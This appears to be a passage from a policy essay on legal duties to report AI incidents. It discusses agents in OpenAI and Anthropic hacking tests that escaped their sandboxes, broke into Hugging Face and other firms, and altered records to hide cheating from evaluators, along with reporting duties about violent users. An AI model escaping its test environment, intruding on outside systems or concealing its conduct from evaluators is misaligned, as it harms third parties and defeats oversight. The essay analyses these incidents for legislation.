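June 27 was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. By then, one team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and responders knew that agents in a hacking test were probing the company's network. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that in early July its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. A law could treat OpenAI as knowing of the danger by June 27 if it counted what a careful developer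 would have learned by combining its teams' information. Under the timetable proposed earlier, OpenAI would then have had to contain the danger by June 29, twelve days before the intrusion began.

The company responded much faster on July 5, when it shut down the compromised service within a day. But it restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw. A rule against restarting the tests until someone had tried to defeat the new controls might have prevented this, although whoever tried could have missed the same flaw.

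Anthropic had no actual knowledge of the problem until July 23. It accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the test logs live would have helped it find the problem sooner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring could have stopped some of them partway through. To cover these incidents before July, a law would have had to require such monitoring and treat the company as knowing what the monitoring would have shown.

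Even a serious search can miss something. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and overlooked the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The law should require a reasonable search but allow for incidents missed in good faith.

A developer could argue that the danger was not substantial. The Claude models took several hundred rows of data from one company, and a malicious program that one of them published ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI's models copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. But one Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application, and it could have broken into a hospital's systems instead. A drafter can avoid this dispute by adding to the agency's published list any finding that a model escaped its test environment or entered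 an outside system without permission.

These cases also show two weaknesses in the redrafted rule. First, it covers only a model that the developer "has made available", so it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It should also cover models that a company is testing or using internally. Second, it places no duty on outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Whoever runs a test should have a similar duty to stop it.

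Second, the timetable requires the developer to notify the agency but not the organizations its model has broken into. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and they could not replace stolen passwords until somebody told them. The agency should also warn other developers. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so an official warning in early July might have led it to look sooner.

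Anthropic's incidents also support letting the agency extend the 30-day deadline for a correction. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mostly an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. On September 9, 47 days after finding the first three incidents, it withdrew that explanation. It now thought its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the systems were real. Closing the internet connection had fixed the test environment, but it had not fixed the models' behavior. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

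### Why the intrusion fell outside California's law

The intrusion caused neither an injury nor a catastrophe, so it could count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only through the provision on deceptive models. For that provision to apply, the models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the law arguably did not apply, though the answer is unclear.

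KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers a test designed to provoke the deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

The evidence of deception has also become stronger since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. OpenAI's technical report describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from evaluators. Catastrophic risk remains the hardest part to prove. California's attorney general could point out that OpenAI itself now calls the models' hacking abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the damage was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe, and a court might hesitate to infer a catastrophic risk from one intrusion.

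A report to the state would have added little by then. OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion a day after connecting it to its models, and SB 53 would have given it 15 days to report it. The state most needed to hear about the events of June 27 and July 5, which took place inside OpenAI's own network and had no outside victim yet.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

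### What OpenAI asked California to change

On July 15, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's view that states should keep to a few core requirements. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, warned of "policy creep". Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

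The request was an improvement on the existing law. It would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to some of the earlier warning signs. Compulsory monitoring would also have made it harder for Anthropic's incidents to go unnoticed for months. But the definition would not cover an attack that shut down a hospital without exposing confidential information, or the pathogen results. OpenAI also did not propose a deadline for stopping a dangerous test.

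Fortune (2026) pointed out that such safeguards are expensive, so a law requiring them could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That risk is a reason to check the law's details, but it doesn't make monitoring a bad idea.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, names the intrusion as an example but would not require anyone to report one like it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut their models down if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But its duty to report covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from July 13, before anyone outside had heard of the break-in. The sponsors should remove the exception for testing, because developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards in closed tests.

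### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

The redrafted clause would not apply to a user who plans a shooting, because the danger comes from that person and the model may be working normally.

The leading precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Lior retells the facts in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

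The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Those steps may include warning the person or telling the police. Most states now have some version of this duty.

The duty covers dangers that a therapist recognized and dangers that the therapist should have recognized under the standards of the profession. Justice Stanley Mosk objected to including the second kind because he doubted that psychiatry had reliable standards for predicting violence. AI companies have even less basis for predicting it.

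Requiring an identifiable victim can exclude very serious threats. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood if he got out. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood, because he had not threatened a particular child.

### Tumbler Ridge

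On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school, and finally herself.

OpenAI had known about her ChatGPT account for about eight months. Its abuse-detection systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided against it and banned the account. About a dozen employees took part in the discussion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

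The decision depended on OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police, which The Standard quotes as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The Journal described the missing element as an imminent threat. A credible plan for an attack eight months later would meet the threshold The Standard quotes, but it would not be an imminent threat. OpenAI has said it found neither credible nor imminent planning.

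Sixteen days after the attack, the company said that changes it had since made to its policy would have led it to refer the same messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company also promised the Canadian government further steps. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

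A rule modeled on *Tarasoff* might not have required a report, because the case would resemble *Thompson* if the messages named no victim. A report also might not have prevented the attack. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the police had already dealt with the attacker over her mental health, and in *Tarasoff* the police had held Poddar and released him. But a report would have given officers a chance to connect the messages with what they already knew about her.

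Banning the account was a weak response to this kind of danger because a banned user can still carry out an attack, whereas a model that has been switched off can't act. The ban also ended the conversations in which the company might have seen a plan develop.

### Florida State University

OpenAI seems to have known much less before the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, which killed two people. The company says it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, only after learning of the attack, and then gave the information to the police.

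Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. He accuses ChatGPT of giving the suspect in the Florida State University shooting specific advice on weapons, timing and location, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers available in many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

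On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) lists claims of negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability. These claims all rest on existing law, and none is based on a specific duty to report a dangerous user.

Uthmeier thinks there should be one, or something close to it. In September he argued that the suspect's questions should at least have prompted a warning to the police, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). But the legislation he announced, which nobody had yet drafted, takes another approach. State AG Report describes a rule that would make a business liable if an AI system it owns, controls or distributes is involved in a crime. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot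 companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes a narrower group, companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. These companies could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state.

This liability arises after a crime and, as described, doesn't depend on what the company knew, so a company that promptly reported a user could owe as much as one that ignored him. A drafter who wanted companies to give warnings would have to penalize failing to report and give credit for reporting. "Practical control" is the better test for who holds the duty, because a shop that only resells a chatbot cannot see what its users write.

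On September 28, the state also asked a court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier justified the request by saying that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A ban on new models makes some sense as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would do very little about a user who asks an existing model about guns.

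### A thousand false alarms for each attacker

The strongest objection to a duty to report users is that most of the people flagged would be innocent, which is also why an automated flag is a poor trigger for a duty to act. If 1 in every 1 million users is planning an attack, and a program again catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other users, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker.

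On a service with 500 million users, the program would flag about 495 of the 500 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people. The police could not investigate everyone flagged, and many of the innocent people would be novelists, worried parents or people with dark thoughts they would never act on.

Human review greatly reduces the number of innocent people reported. If reviewers pass on 90 percent of the real attackers and 1 percent of the innocent people, the police receive about 446 reports of attackers and 5,000 of innocent people, or about 11 innocent people for each attacker. The other 54 of the 500 attackers are not reported. These rates are invented and probably too optimistic, because reviewers read the same messages as the program and are likely to misunderstand some of the same jokes.

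Whether 11 to 1 is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Checking records or making a quiet visit may be reasonable, but sending armed officers to 5,000 innocent households could easily get somebody killed.

### Privacy and people who need help

Lior argues that a duty to report may be less controversial for AI companies than for therapists, because companies have much weaker duties of confidentiality, at least in the United States. But users confide in chatbots about many of the same things they would tell a therapist, and a law that weakens their privacy further needs limits. It could restrict a report to the relevant messages, bar the police from using them to investigate unrelated minor offenses, and require the police to delete reports that lead nowhere.

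People may also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect to be reported. Justice William Clark argued this in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, predicting that patients would avoid treatment and that violence would increase. Some evidence supports his view. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent. Comparisons between states can't rule out every other explanation, and talking to a chatbot may not prevent violence as well as therapy does. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep the duty narrow.

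A duty to report users also gives companies a reason not to monitor them. For hacking tests, compulsory monitoring is a good answer, because the logs belong to the developer and record what its own models did. Compulsory monitoring of users would mean reading the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so a duty based on actual knowledge is better here. US law already treats images of child sexual abuse this way. An online service must report those it knows about but does not have to search for them. Many large companies search anyway, though known images are far easier to recognize than a plan for an attack.

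Lior proposes a narrow duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. It might read as follows.

> A company must tell the police within 24 hours if a trained reviewer concludes from a user's messages that the user credibly intends to kill or seriously injure another person. The company does not have to know who the victim would be or when the attack would happen. Describing, imagining or asking about violence is not enough by itself.

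This drops *Tarasoff*'s requirement of an identifiable victim, because many mass shooters have no particular victim in mind. It also drops the requirement that an attack be imminent. At Tumbler Ridge, the result would have depended on whether the reviewers found the attacker's intention credible, and they could no longer have dismissed the case because no attack was imminent. At Florida State, the duty would probably not have arisen, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have reviewed the account.

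### Knowledge in one case, danger in the other

Once a company learns that its model is breaking into a stranger's computers, it can hardly dispute that it must stop the model and is able to. The testing cases therefore depend mainly on knowledge, that is, on whether OpenAI should have connected its warnings by June 27 and whether Anthropic should have read its logs before July.

OpenAI knew about the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, because about a dozen employees had discussed it. The company's definition of the danger decided the case, and a later change to that definition would have reversed the result. In the Florida case, OpenAI apparently had not noticed the suspect. A law that expected it to notice would also need a definition of the danger, because it would have to say which questions about guns are dangerous. With 1,000 innocent people flagged for each attacker, a loose definition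 would overwhelm the reviewers and the police.

A single clause would work badly for both kinds of case. In cases involving a developer's own tests, the law can define the danger broadly and treat the company as knowing whatever proper monitoring would have shown. In cases involving users, the law should define the danger narrowly and require a report only when a person at the company has recognized the danger.
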